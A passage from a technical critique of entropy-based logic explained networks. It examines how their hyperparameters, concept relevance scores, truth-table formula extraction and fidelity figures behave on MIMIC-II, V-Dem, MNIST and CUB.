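For the four main tasks, Barbiero and colleagues chose λ and τ by a grid search that aimed for high network accuracy and high formula accuracy. Formula length was not part of the stated objective. The last two columns below, calculated from their settings, show the largest gap a concept can have and still be kept, and the most the penalty can add to the loss, which occurs when all concepts have equal shares.

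| Task | λ | τ | Permitted gap in γ | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 10⁻³ | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.009 |
| V-Dem | 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 3.47 | 0.00009 |
| MNIST | 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3.47 | 0.0000005 |
| CUB | 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The settings differ so much across the four tasks that "the entropy-based network" is hardly the same method on each. On MNIST, the penalty is close to zero and the permitted gap is wide. Every minterm in the rules extracted for "even" and "odd" contains all ten digit concepts, so the layer excluded none of them. The two tasks with a low temperature τ also have the larger values of λ, so comparing tasks can't separate the effects of λ and τ.

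A grid on V-Dem comes closer to doing so. Barbiero and colleagues trained networks with three temperatures and four values of λ, and kept the other settings fixed. The average formula lengths, with standard errors over five cross-validation folds, were:

| τ | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 2.50 ± 0.76 | 3.10 ± 0.83 | 2.00 ± 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.50 ± 0.50 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | 3.25 ± 0.92 | 2.00 ± 0.22 |
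| 6 | 3.30 ± 0.64 | 2.70 ± 0.58 | 1.80 ± 0.25 | 2.12 ± 0.43 |

Formula length does not fall steadily as λ increases in any row. Averaged over the three temperatures, the lengths are 2.50, 2.27, 2.72 and 2.04 literals, from the weakest penalty to the strongest. The strongest penalty gives the shortest formulas on average, but they are only about half a literal shorter than those from the weakest, a difference that could be due to chance given the standard errors. τ also makes little difference, with averages of 2.33, 2.34 and 2.48 for the three temperatures. Network accuracy stays between 94.05% and 94.86% across all settings.

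Barbiero and colleagues describe these effects as minor, which fits the numbers. That description fits less well with their statement elsewhere that a higher λ makes the shares sparser. The grid doesn't test that statement directly, because it shows the length of the final formula and not the shares or the number of retained concepts.

Two of the reported results also differ without explanation. With τ = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵, the main V-Dem experiment gave an average length of 3.10, but the grid gives 1.60. This difference of 1.50 is nearly as large as the range of averages across the whole grid, which is 1.70. Either some other setting differed, or repeating the experiment can change the length about as much as changing λ a thousandfold.

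### What produces the sparsity

The flat results for λ don't prove that the penalty has no effect. Even λ = 10⁻⁶ might be enough to determine which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, and raising λ further would then change little. Adam, the optimiser Barbiero and colleagues used, makes this more plausible because it rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. If a weight gets almost no gradient from the cross-entropy, a small penalty can therefore move it nearly as fast as a large one, provided the penalty's gradient is well above the small constant Adam uses in the rescaling. A run with λ = 0 would show whether the penalty matters at all, but the grid doesn't include one.

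A simpler explanation for the lack of an effect from τ may be that the network can compensate for it. The relevance scores depend only on the ratios γⱼ/τ. If τ doubles and training also doubles the first-layer weights and biases, the scores stay the same and the hidden values double. With ReLU units, halving the next layer's weights then restores the original output. Any function and concept selection possible at τ = 4 is therefore also possible at τ = 6. The temperature still affects where training begins and how far the weights have to move, but it doesn't limit the number of concepts in the trained network. The grid also covers only the narrow range from 4 to 6, which excludes the 0.7 used for MIMIC-II and CUB.

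The architecture doesn't force sparsity either. What reaches the hidden neurons from concept j is its weights multiplied by its relevance score, with a total size of

γⱼ exp(−(γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ).

As γⱼ goes from 0 to γₘₐₓ, the effective weight rises steadily from 0 to γₘₐₓ. An entropy layer can therefore reproduce the effective weights of any ordinary linear layer, sparse or not, with a suitable γ for each concept.

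The architecture does change the course of training. In an ordinary layer, increasing one concept's weights has no direct effect on the contribution of the others. In an entropy layer, raising the largest γ by 0.1 at τ = 0.7 multiplies every other relevance score by exp(−0.1/0.7), or about 0.87. A concept that gains an early lead can therefore extend it, even without a penalty. This could explain much of the sparsity on V-Dem, but it remains a hypothesis until someone compares an unpenalised entropy layer with an ordinary one.

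Some of the brevity also arises after training. The V-Dem formula for non-electoral democracies joins five single literals with OR. Since a minterm includes every retained concept, simplification must have shortened this formula. At this stage, users of the authors' code library, PyTorch, Explain!, can also cap the length of each minterm and set the number of top explanations to use, which is three by default, according to the library's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*. Formula length alone therefore can't show how many concepts the entropy layer selected.

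### Weight size as a measure of relevance

All of this assumes that larger weights mean a more relevant concept. Barbiero and colleagues claim this only "in a first approximation", and some small cases show where it fails.

Concepts in real data are often correlated. Suppose two entries in a hospital record always have the same value, and a network needs a total weight of 3 on that value. It could give each entry 1.5, or give one entry 3 and the other 0. Both options produce the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, but at τ = 0.7 the entropy for these two concepts is 0.69 with the even split and about 0.07 with the uneven one. The entropy penalty therefore favours keeping a single entry, and which one it is may depend on the random starting weights. A low score means only that the network could make its predictions without the concept, given the others. A doctor reading the formula might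 wrongly assume that the concept is unrelated to the outcome.

Later layers can also cancel a concept whose first-layer weights are large. Take τ = 0.7 and two hidden units. Concept c₁ has a weight of 1 to both, so γ₁ = 2, and c₂ has a weight of 1 to the first unit only, so γ₂ = 1. The relevance scores are 1 and 0.24. The hidden values are

h₁ = ReLU(c₁ + 0.24c₂) and h₂ = ReLU(c₁).

If the class score is 10(h₁ − h₂) − 1, it equals 2.4c₂ − 1. The prediction then depends only on c₂, yet the 0.5 cut keeps c₁ and drops c₂. These weights are hand-picked, and training is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation. Adam's weight decay, which gradually shrinks all weights, also works against it. But γ is calculated from the first layer alone, so it doesn't reflect partial cancellation either.

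The same function can even lead to different selections. The two networks below have a ReLU layer after the entropy layer and use τ = 0.7:

| | γ₁ | γ₂ | Score of c₂ | Effective size of c₁ | Effective size of c₂ | Is c₂ kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.00 | 0.655 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.4 | yes |
| Network 2 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 0.46 | 4.0 | 1.6 | no |

The effective size is γ multiplied by the relevance score. Both effective sizes are four times as large in network 2 as in network 1. If network 2's first-layer biases are also four times as large and its next-layer weights a quarter as large, the two networks give the same output for every input. Yet c₂ can appear in the formula of network 1 and not in that of network 2. The entropy penalty is lower for network 2 because its shares are less equal, so training can reduce the penalty by scaling up the first layer and scaling down the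 next layer's weights, without changing any prediction.

The example supplied with PyTorch, Explain! avoids most of these difficulties. It trains an entropy-based network on XOR with 100 dummy features added, and recovers the correct formula, with a length of four and 100% accuracy. The dummy features are zero in every sample. They carry no information and correlate with nothing. A dummy feature can affect the output only if it has the largest γ, because its weights then determine how far the layer scales down the two real features. Otherwise the cross-entropy gives its weights no gradient, and only the penalty and weight decay act on them. Features that vary at random, or that partly duplicate the two real ones, would make a harder test. (The example doesn't specify a temperature, and the default in PyTorch, Explain!'s *Logic layers* is 0.6, which permits a gap of 0.42.)

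A more direct way to measure relevance would be to change one concept at a time in a trained network and count how many predictions change. None of the six metrics that Barbiero and colleagues use does this. These metrics evaluate the network, the formula or the agreement between the two, so they can show that a selection worked badly overall but not which concept received the wrong relevance score.

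## How a class formula is built from a trained network

The relevance scores determine which concepts a class formula may use, and building the formula takes no further training. Barbiero and colleagues run a set of samples through the trained network. For each sample, they record which of the retained concepts are present and whether the network assigns the sample to the class. They then turn this record into a DNF formula. They formally define the formula as the disjunction of the minterms of all samples that the network assigns to the class. In practice, they add minterms one at a time and stop when this no longer improves the result. The formal definition and the practical procedure can give quite different formulas for the same network.

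### The procedure step by step

The practical version has seven steps for each class:

1. Run every sample through the network, and threshold its concept scores and the network's output for the class at 0.5.
2. Drop every concept whose relevance score for the class is below 0.5.
3. Write one row per sample, with the values of the retained concepts followed by the output. The result is the empirical truth table.
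4. Turn each row with output 1 into a minterm, and remove duplicates.
5. Rank the minterms by support, the number of samples each one covers.
6. Join the minterms with OR in that order, for as long as the formula's accuracy on a validation set keeps improving.
7. Simplify the result, for example with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for finding a shorter equivalent formula.

An ordinary truth table lists every combination of values exactly once. The empirical table has one row per sample, so some combinations appear many times and others never. Barbiero and colleagues note this difference but say the empirical table can produce formulas in the same way. This is true only if repeated combinations always have the same output.

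Samples with the same row in the table can get different outputs, because the network computes its output from the exact scores of all concepts, including the dropped ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever the scores of c₁ and c₂ differ by more than 0.3. The samples (0.9, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.9) both become (1, 1) in the table, but the output is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Samples that differ only in a dropped concept can also share a row and get different outputs.

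Ranking minterms by support is meant to keep such exceptions out of the formula. Ciravegna and colleagues note that many samples share the same minterm, so a large class doesn't necessarily need a long formula. Rare minterms may come from outliers, and including them would be a sort of "explanation overfitting".

### A worked example with 100 samples

Suppose a network keeps two concepts for a class, and 100 samples give this table:

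| c₁ | c₂ | Samples with output 1 | Samples with output 0 | Minterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 2 | c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ |
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 | ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 | c₁ ∧ c₂ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | none |

We also assume that the validation set has the same proportions and that every output matches the true label, so the formula's accuracy equals its fidelity.

The formal definition includes every combination that has output 1 for at least one sample. Joining the three minterms gives c₁ ∨ c₂, which is right on 40 + 15 + 3 + 20 = 78 samples. The row (1, 1) is included because three of its samples have output 1, so the formula is wrong on the other 20 samples in that row.

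The ranked procedure starts with the minterm that covers the most samples with output 1:

| Minterms joined | Formula | Samples it is right on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ | 80 |
| 2 | (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) | 95 |
| 3 | c₁ ∨ c₂ | 78 |

The third minterm lowers the accuracy, so the procedure stops at two. The formula is XOR, and it is right on 95 samples.

Each minterm covers a different row, so adding one affects only the samples on that row. If p of them have output 1 and n have output 0, the number of samples the formula classifies correctly changes by p − n. A minterm therefore improves accuracy only if most samples on its row have output 1. If accuracy instead means the F1 score for the class, a minterm helps if p/(p + n) is more than half the current F1 score. XOR has an F1 score of 0.96 here, so the next row would need more than 48% of its samples to have output 1. That row, (1,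 1), has 13%, so the procedure stops at the same point. For a weak formula with an F1 score of 0.4, a row would need only more than 20%.

The result also depends on which samples count toward a minterm's support. Barbiero and colleagues define support as the number of samples for which the minterm holds. Taken literally, this includes samples with output 0, so the supports are 42 for (1, 0), 23 for (1, 1) and 15 for (0, 1). The procedure then tries (1, 1) second, accuracy falls from 80 to 63, and the procedure stops with c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ before reaching (0, 1), the only row where every output is 1. If it skipped unhelpful minterms instead of stopping, it would give XOR in either order.

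Stopping early can also exclude rare but genuine cases. Suppose a combination makes up 1% of the data and always has output 1. A validation set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, adding the minterm leaves the accuracy unchanged, and the procedure stops. In hospital records, the excluded combination could be an uncommon illness.

When the network's outputs differ from the true labels, the stopping rule favours formulas that predict the labels over ones that reproduce the network, because formula accuracy depends on the labels. Suppose the network outputs 1 for all 15 samples in the row (0, 1), but nine of them have the label 0. Adding that minterm now changes the number of correct labels by 6 − 9 = −3, so the procedure stops at c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. This formula predicts 89 labels correctly, against 86 for XOR, but agrees with the network on only 80 samples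 instead of 95. It leaves out the network's mistake on this row, which a doctor checking the network would want to see.

If the goal is to predict the labels, the network may not be needed. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024) describes a method that searches for the DNF formula with the fewest errors on the data. For a fixed set of concepts, this means keeping exactly the rows where most labels are 1, which gives XOR in the original example. The method tries up to ten attributes under cross-validation. Among the formulas within one percentage point of the best accuracy, it picks the one with the fewest attributes, then refits it on all the training data. A LEN adds something only if its network selects better concepts than this search does, or if its formula describes a network that people use anyway.

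### Extraction in the code library

The documentation of PyTorch, Explain! lists two extraction functions with different defaults. `explain_class`, for a single class, takes the top three minterms and tries all seven possible combinations. In the worked example, XOR is the best of the seven however the minterms are ranked. `explain_classes`, for several classes, allows up to 1,000 minterms and by default does not try all combinations, which would be impossible for that many. The two functions can therefore return different formulas for the same network.

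A limit of three minterms is also too low for some correct rules. On MNIST, the minterm version of "even" needs five, so a formula with three would miss two of the digits. The XOR example in the repository of Ciravegna and colleagues sets the limit to two, exactly the number XOR needs, so the correct formula there depended partly on a well-chosen limit.

The optional cap on minterm length can reduce accuracy, because a shortened minterm covers more than one row. In the worked example, shortening c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ to c₁ adds the whole row (1, 1) and reduces the number of correctly classified samples from 80 to 63. Simplification is a separate option and is off by default.

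An earlier version of the single-class function, described in PyTorch Explain's *Get logic explanations from the neural model*, extracts the formula from one set of samples and validates it on another. Barbiero and colleagues' code example passes the same samples for both, which does no harm because the example is XOR with every combination present. On real data, using the same samples would weaken the protection against outliers, because a combination that occurs once, with output 1, always improves accuracy on the sample it came from.

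The default thresholds are 0.5 for concepts and 0 for outputs. An output threshold of 0 makes sense if the network returns a raw score that a sigmoid would convert to a probability, since σ(0) = 0.5. The XOR example in the package description of PyTorch, Explain! works this way. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network whose class scores go through a softmax. Adding 5 to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but can move several classes above 0 and so change their truth tables.

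### When the formula can match the network exactly

Barbiero and colleagues state the relation between a class formula φ and the thresholded network output f̄ as an equivalence:

∀ĉ: φ(ĉ) ↔ f̄(ĉ),

where ĉ is a combination of thresholded values for the retained concepts. This treats the output as a function of ĉ. In the worked example it isn't one, because the combination (1, 1) has output 1 for three samples and output 0 for 20. A formula has to give all 23 the same answer, so it must be wrong on at least three of them. It must also be wrong on at least two samples in the row (1, 0). No formula over these two concepts can therefore agree with the network on more than 95 of the 100 samples, and XOR reaches this limit.

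The equivalence holds on the observed samples if no combination has conflicting outputs and the formula includes every combination with output 1. When there are conflicts, the formula from the formal definition is still true for every sample with output 1, because each contributes its own minterm. Its only errors are samples with output 0 that it wrongly includes. The ranked procedure does not guarantee this. On XOR, its formula leaves out three samples with output 1 and includes two with output 0. On the real tasks, Barbiero and colleagues measured agreement ranging from 79% on MIMIC-II to 99.9% on CUB.

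Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into several finer ones when different samples end up with the same combination. In the earlier case of (0.9, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.9), dividing c₂ into "medium" and "high" would separate the two samples. Each split adds a column to the table and may make the minterms longer. If the conflict comes from a dropped concept, splitting doesn't help, and that concept would have to be put back in the table.

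### What "first-order" means

First-order logic has variables for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). LEN formulas use a small part of this. Ciravegna and colleagues treat each concept as a one-place predicate, a property that a single sample either has or lacks. Written out in full, the XOR rule is

∀c: y(c) ↔ (c₁(c) ∧ ¬c₂(c)) ∨ (¬c₁(c) ∧ c₂(c)),

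where y(c) means that sample c belongs to the class. There is one variable, one quantifier at the front, and no predicate that relates one sample to another. To check the rule for a given sample, one only needs to know which of its concepts are true. That is propositional logic, and the quantifier merely adds that the same propositional formula applies to every sample. The same kind of data, with objects described by one-place ("unary") relations, appears in the work of Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023), in *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*. They call their explanations Boolean formulas, and this name would fit LEN formulas too.

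Full first-order logic can express rules that LEN formulas can't. "The country has a democratic neighbour" would be

∃d: neighbour(c, d) ∧ democracy(d),

which needs a second variable and a two-place predicate. A LEN could use this condition only if someone worked it out for each country beforehand and supplied it as a concept. The restriction has an advantage, since a finite truth table is enough to decide whether two LEN formulas are equivalent. No algorithm can decide this for all formulas of first-order logic.

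### What "for every" covers

The empirical truth table contains only observed samples, but the published rules quantify over much more. Barbiero and colleagues quantify over all combinations of the retained concepts and, when an encoder supplies the concepts, over all possible inputs to the encoder. Ciravegna and colleagues quantify over the whole concept space and state that they assume the rules generalise to combinations not covered in training.

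A DNF formula built from minterms is false for any combination that never occurred, whatever the network would output, because that combination has no minterm. This does no harm if the combination is impossible, such as a patient whose age is both low and high. But a combination may also be missing because it is rare, and the table doesn't show whether a missing combination is rare or impossible.

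On MNIST, only ten of the 1,024 combinations of digit concepts have exactly one digit present. Barbiero and colleagues write the rule for "odd" as

one ⊕ three ⊕ five ⊕ seven ⊕ nine,

where ⊕ is XOR, and describe it as the logically correct answer. The extracted minterms give the same results on those ten combinations, but not everywhere. If the encoder scores an unclear image above 0.5 for both "three" and "eight", the chain of XORs is true because it contains one true concept, while the minterm formula is false because no minterm has two digits. The data can't determine which of these formulas describes the network on such an image. One would have to feed the combination to the network and look at the output.

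Even a row without conflicts may have exceptions that the samples missed. In the worked example, all 15 samples in the row (0, 1) have output 1. If they are a random sample of such cases, the true exception rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Three directions for a rule

An equivalence between a class and its formula combines two claims that can be useful separately. If class membership implies the formula, anything that fails the formula is outside the class, which helps to rule out a diagnosis. If the formula implies class membership, anything that satisfies the formula is in the class, which helps to confirm a diagnosis.

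In the worked example, the best formula depends on the purpose. All 58 samples in the class satisfy c₁ ∨ c₂, so "class implies formula" holds for every sample. All 15 samples that satisfy ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ are in the class, so "formula implies class" holds for every sample, although this formula misses the other 43 members. No formula makes both implications hold for every sample, and XOR comes closest.

Ciravegna and colleagues give a training loss for each direction. With y as the true label and f as the network's output between 0 and 1, the losses for one sample are:

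| Rule | Loss | y = 1, f = 0.3 | y = 0, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class implies formula | max(0, y − f) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Formula implies class | max(0, f − y) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both | −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f) | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The loss for "class implies formula" penalises low outputs for class members and ignores everything else. The loss for "formula implies class" penalises high outputs for non-members only. The loss for both directions is the usual cross-entropy. (The paper prints it without the minus signs, so minimising it as printed would reward wrong answers.)

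Each one-way loss has a trivial solution. A network that always outputs 1 has zero loss under "class implies formula", and one that always outputs 0 has zero loss under "formula implies class". Ciravegna and colleagues therefore require a further condition on the network, such as leaving out the biases, to determine its behaviour where there are no training samples. All their supervised experiments use the two-way rule with cross-entropy, so those experiments don't show how well the one-way losses work.

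These losses also act on the network, whereas the rule is about the formula. Suppose training with the first loss produces a network that outputs 1 for every member of the class. Joining all the minterms gives a formula that is true for every observed member. If the ranked procedure then drops a minterm that covers a few members, "class implies formula" no longer holds. Preserving the direction of the implication would require a stopping rule that also depends on it.

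PyTorch, Explain! has an option to score a formula as a material implication, "if A, then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. If the rule is "formula implies class", a formula that is always false scores 100%, because it is never true for an example outside the class. A score for this one direction means little unless it is reported with the share of the class that the formula covers.

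### Gaps and overlaps between class formulas

A network usually predicts the class with the highest score, so every input gets exactly one class. Class formulas have no scores, and the procedure builds each one from its own table, so an input can satisfy several formulas or none.

In the worked example, the formulas for the two classes overlap if the network has a second output for the opposite class, equal to 1 whenever the first is 0. Joining every combination where this second output is 1 at least once gives c₁ ∨ ¬c₂. Both this formula and the one for the original class, c₁ ∨ c₂, are true whenever c₁ is present, as it is in 65 of the 100 samples. The ranked procedure avoids this overlap here. It counts the samples with output 1 for the opposite class, joins (1, 1) and (0, 0), and leaves out (1, 0), which gives the negation of XOR.

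This works only because both classes use the same concepts. A formula and its negation always depend on the same concepts, but the entropy layer selects concepts for each class separately. The V-Dem formula for electoral democracies depends on three concepts and the one for other regimes depends on five, so they can't be exact opposites. Some combination of the five concepts must make both formulas true or both false. For example, if the first formula requires its three concepts to be present, and the second is true whenever any of the five is absent, then both are true for a country that has those three but lacks equal access to power. The data may not contain such countries.

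On CUB, encoder errors can also cause gaps. Suppose a species has a formula with four literals joined by AND, and the encoder gets each of the four concepts right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The formula is then true for only 81% of the photographs of that species. The rest satisfy no formula unless another species' formula happens to be true for them. The network can still choose the right species for these photographs, because a slightly low concept score may not change which class scores highest.

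Thresholding the network's outputs can exclude a sample before any formula is built. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it predicts the first, but a threshold of 0.5 sets all three outputs to 0. The sample then contributes no minterm to any class formula.

The form of a formula also affects which inputs satisfy it. An MNIST image that the encoder scores as both "three" and "eight" satisfies the XOR chains for both "odd" and "even", since each chain contains one of the two digits, but it satisfies neither minterm formula.

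Ciravegna and colleagues handle gaps by assuming that every point of the concept space belongs to at least one class. Joining all the class formulas with OR then gives a formula that is true everywhere. They concede that this formula may be of little significance. It reduces to "true" if the classes cover all combinations of concepts, but it is informative when some combinations are missing. On MNIST, for example, joining the minterm formulas for "odd" and "even" gives "exactly one digit is present", which describes the dataset rather than either class.

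They suggest rewriting such a formula in conjunctive normal form, an AND of ORs, so that each part is a separate rule that holds everywhere. For MNIST this takes 46 parts. One requires at least one digit to be present, and the other 45 each rule out two particular digits being present together. The rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer. The formula (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀ ∧ b₂₀) has 40 literals, but its conjunctive normal form has 2²⁰ parts, or about a million.

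Classifying with the formulas alone requires an extra rule for inputs that match several classes or none. Barbiero and colleagues report F1 scores computed separately for each class formula, so a good average doesn't show how often an input matches exactly one class.

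## Fidelity of the formula to the network

For one class, fidelity is the share of samples on which the class formula and the network give the same yes-or-no answer. Over N samples it is

fidelity = (1/N) Σₙ [φ(ĉₙ) = f̄(cₙ)],

where the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. The true labels don't enter the calculation.

In a two-class task, fidelity still limits how accurate the formula can be. Let d be the share of samples on which the formula and the network differ, and e the share on which the network is wrong. The formula is wrong on at least |d − e| and at most d + e of the samples. On MIMIC-II, Barbiero and colleagues report a fidelity of 79.11% and a network accuracy of 79.05%. If fidelity is simply the share of samples on which the two agree, d and e are both about 21%, and the formula could be wrong on anywhere from almost none to about 42% of patients. On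 V-Dem, d is 9.1% and e is 5.5%. When the formula and the network differ, exactly one of them is right. The network is wrong in at most 5.5 of those 9.1 percentage points, so the formula is wrong and the network is right on at least 3.6% of the samples.

### Agreement without causation

A formula can match the network on every sample and still contain the wrong concepts. One of the hand-picked networks used earlier to test the relevance scores had the class score 2.4c₂ − 1, yet the 0.5 cutoff kept c₁ and dropped c₂. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are always both present or both absent in the data. The formula "c₁" then has a fidelity of 100%, although removing c₁ from a sample never changes the network's prediction.

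Ciravegna and colleagues argue that a formula such as "snow AND tree" for the class "wolf" would expose a bias in the training images. High fidelity would show that snow and trees go together with the network's wolf predictions, but the network might still rely on some other concept that occurs in the same images. The fidelity figures in both papers don't show whether it does, because they come from unaltered samples.

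### The measured figures

Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy network's fidelity only with that of the ψ network. Ciravegna and colleagues had measured the ψ, μ and ReLU networks on the same four tasks. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Entropy | ψ | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.11 ± 2.02 | 51.63 ± 6.67 | 88.37 ± 2.73 | 75.62 ± 2.07 |
| V-Dem | 90.90 ± 1.23 | 69.67 ± 10.43 | 94.73 ± 2.16 | 96.36 ± 0.64 |
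| MNIST | 99.63 ± 0.00 | 65.68 ± 5.05 | 99.83 ± 0.02 | 99.85 ± 0.02 |
| CUB | 99.86 ± 0.01 | 77.34 ± 0.52 | 95.21 ± 0.25 | 89.28 ± 2.90 |

The two papers report the same ψ figures, apart from a rounding difference, so the figures probably come from the same runs. Decision trees and Bayesian rule lists have 100% fidelity by definition, because their rules make the predictions.

The entropy network's fidelity is 21 to 34 points higher than the ψ network's. Barbiero and colleagues attribute its advantage on this and other metrics to looser constraints, since it has no weight pruning and no penalty on the later layers. The MNIST result suggests that the fidelity gap instead comes from the ψ network's neuron-by-neuron extraction, which the other three networks avoid. The ψ network classified 99.8% of the digits correctly, so it had enough capacity for the task, but its formula matched its predictions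 only 65.68% of the time.

The entropy network has lower fidelity than the μ network on MIMIC-II, V-Dem and MNIST, and higher fidelity only on CUB. Its formulas are shorter on all four tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

The formula's predictions almost always match the network's on MNIST, but they differ in about one case in 11 on V-Dem and about one in five on MIMIC-II. Barbiero and colleagues' conclusion that almost any prediction made with the formula matches the network's, which brings the method "very close to a white box model", is therefore fair for MNIST but too strong for V-Dem and MIMIC-II. A doctor who used the MIMIC-II formula to check the network would often be checking rules that give a different answer from the network's.

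The heading of the paper's table labels these figures "out-of-distribution" fidelity, but according to the text they were measured on unseen test samples in a five-fold cross-validation, which come from the same dataset as the training samples. MIMIC-II covers a single hospital, so the 79.11% doesn't measure how well the formula would match the network on patients at other hospitals.

Ciravegna and colleagues also report fidelity for the MIMIC-II task in which a LEN imitates a black box. They define it there as agreement between the formula and the black box, and again give decision trees 100%. But they also report that the trees match the black box on only 77.53% of patients, so both figures can't be right under that definition. The fidelity figures more likely compare each formula with its own model. If so, the μ network's fidelity of 88.37% and imitation accuracy of 79.44% guarantee that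 its formula agrees with the black box on only 67.8% of patients.

### What 99.86% means on CUB

Barbiero and colleagues define fidelity in words but don't explain how they combine the results for 200 species. If they score each species as yes or no and count matches, an always-false formula would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time, as it would with the labels. At a fidelity of 99.86%, each species' formula would differ from the network on about three of the roughly 2,360 photographs in a test fold. Each species has only about 12 photographs in the fold, so its formula could be missing a quarter of the birds that the network assigns to that species.

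The figures for the other networks make this reading doubtful. Under it, the always-false formula would score higher than the ψ, μ and ReLU networks. The ψ formula for an average species would disagree with its network on more than 500 photographs, although it is meant to pick out only 12 birds. Yet the ψ formulas had an average F1 score of about 76% against the labels, and a formula with that score for one species can make at most seven or eight errors. Both averages could hold only if about a quarter of the species had formulas that are true of almost every bird. The published fidelity may instead be an F1 score between the formula's answers and the network's. An always-false formula would then score zero, and 99.86% would be a strong result.

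### Where the answers diverge

The formula can disagree with the network because of thresholding, dropped concepts, unseen combinations or discarded minterms. *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves only thresholding. If a network computes min{1, x + y}, the inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) both threshold to the truth-table row (0, 0), but their outputs, 0.4 and 0.6, threshold to 0 and 1.

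Dropped concepts make such conflicts more likely, because they stay in the forward pass. Take two concepts with γ = (6, 2) at τ = 5. The second concept's relevance score is exp(−4/5), or 0.45, so the formula leaves it out. With a single hidden unit and positive weights, the network computes 6c₁ + 0.45 × 2c₂, or about 6c₁ + 0.9c₂. Let it assign the class when this value is at least 3.5:

| c₁ | c₂ | Hidden value | Network's answer | Row in the truth table |
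|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | c₁ = 1 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | c₁ = 1 |

One Boolean row gets two answers, and any formula over c₁ alone must be wrong on one of the two samples.

The dropped concept decides the answer only when c₁ lies between about 0.43 and 0.58. Outside that band, the formula "c₁" always agrees with the network. If the scores of c₁ were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half the samples had the second concept, the formula would disagree with the network on about 7.5% of samples. If every score were below 0.4 or above 0.6, it would never disagree. The fidelity of the same label head and formula can therefore vary with the encoder's confidence. This may be one reason for the high figures on MNIST and CUB, where a well-trained encoder should give most concepts scores close to 0 or 1.

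Fidelity is lowest on MIMIC-II, even though its features are already yes-or-no and thresholding them loses nothing. Dropped concepts can still change the network's answer if several act together. For example, at the MIMIC-II temperature of 0.7, suppose the retained concept has γ = 3 and three others have γ = 2.5. Those three have relevance scores of 0.49, just below the cut. Each contributes 2.5 × 0.49, or 1.22, when present, so together they contribute 3.67, more than the retained concept's 3. If the network requires 3.5, it excludes a patient with only the retained feature from the class but includes one with only the three dropped features. The formula "retained feature present" is wrong about both patients. With 90 features, such combinations could be common.

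Unseen combinations lower fidelity when the network's answer is 1, because the formula is usually false for them. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that a new sample has an unseen combination is roughly the share of earlier samples whose combination occurred exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 samples had a combination that no other sample shared, about 3% of new samples would have an unseen combination. A class that retains three concepts has only eight possible combinations, so it will rarely have this problem.

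Discarded minterms matter most where the network is often wrong, because the stopping rule favours matching the labels over matching the network's answers. On MNIST, the network is almost always right, so both aims lead to nearly the same formula. On MIMIC-II, the network misclassifies about a fifth of the patients, so a formula that matches the labels better can match the network worse.

Barbiero and colleagues report only the total disagreement, but a few extra checks on the test samples could separate its causes. One could round the concept scores before they enter the network, set the dropped concepts to zero, count the samples with new combinations, and put the discarded minterms back into the formula. If setting the dropped concepts to zero changed most of the MIMIC-II predictions on which the network and the formula disagree, the relevance cut would be the main cause, and keeping more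 concepts should help.

### The adversarial test

Attackers can make a classifier give a wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Ciravegna and colleagues tested whether LEN formulas help detect such images. They trained an image network (a ResNet18) on CUB to predict both the species and the bird attributes, and attacked its species predictions with APGD-CE, a standard method. They then rejected images whose predictions violated the formulas that the ψ, μ and ReLU networks had produced earlier.

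If an attack changes the predicted species from yellow-headed blackbird to crow but the network still predicts a yellow forehead, the predicted species and attributes no longer fit the formula for crows, and the defence rejects the image. Ciravegna and colleagues report that this defence significantly increased accuracy under attack. The ReLU network's more detailed formulas protected the classifier better than the μ network's, but took more computation.

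The test shows that the formulas capture regularities in the bird data. It doesn't measure their fidelity, because the defended classifier is a different model and the entropy network that produced the formulas was not part of the test. A formula that described its own network badly could still work well here if it was true of the birds. The attack, as described, targeted only the species. An attacker who knew the formulas could try to change the attributes as well, so that the altered predictions satisfied the formulas.

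Testing fidelity under attack would mean searching for small input changes that make the formula and its network disagree. In the example with γ = (6, 2), a sample with c₁ = 0.60 and c₂ = 0 has a hidden value of 3.6, and both the network and the formula "c₁" classify it as positive. Lowering c₁ to 0.57 reduces the hidden value to 3.42, so the network now classifies the sample as negative while the formula still classifies it as positive. An average over ordinary test samples can hide this weakness if few lie near the threshold.

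### Checking a formula for every input

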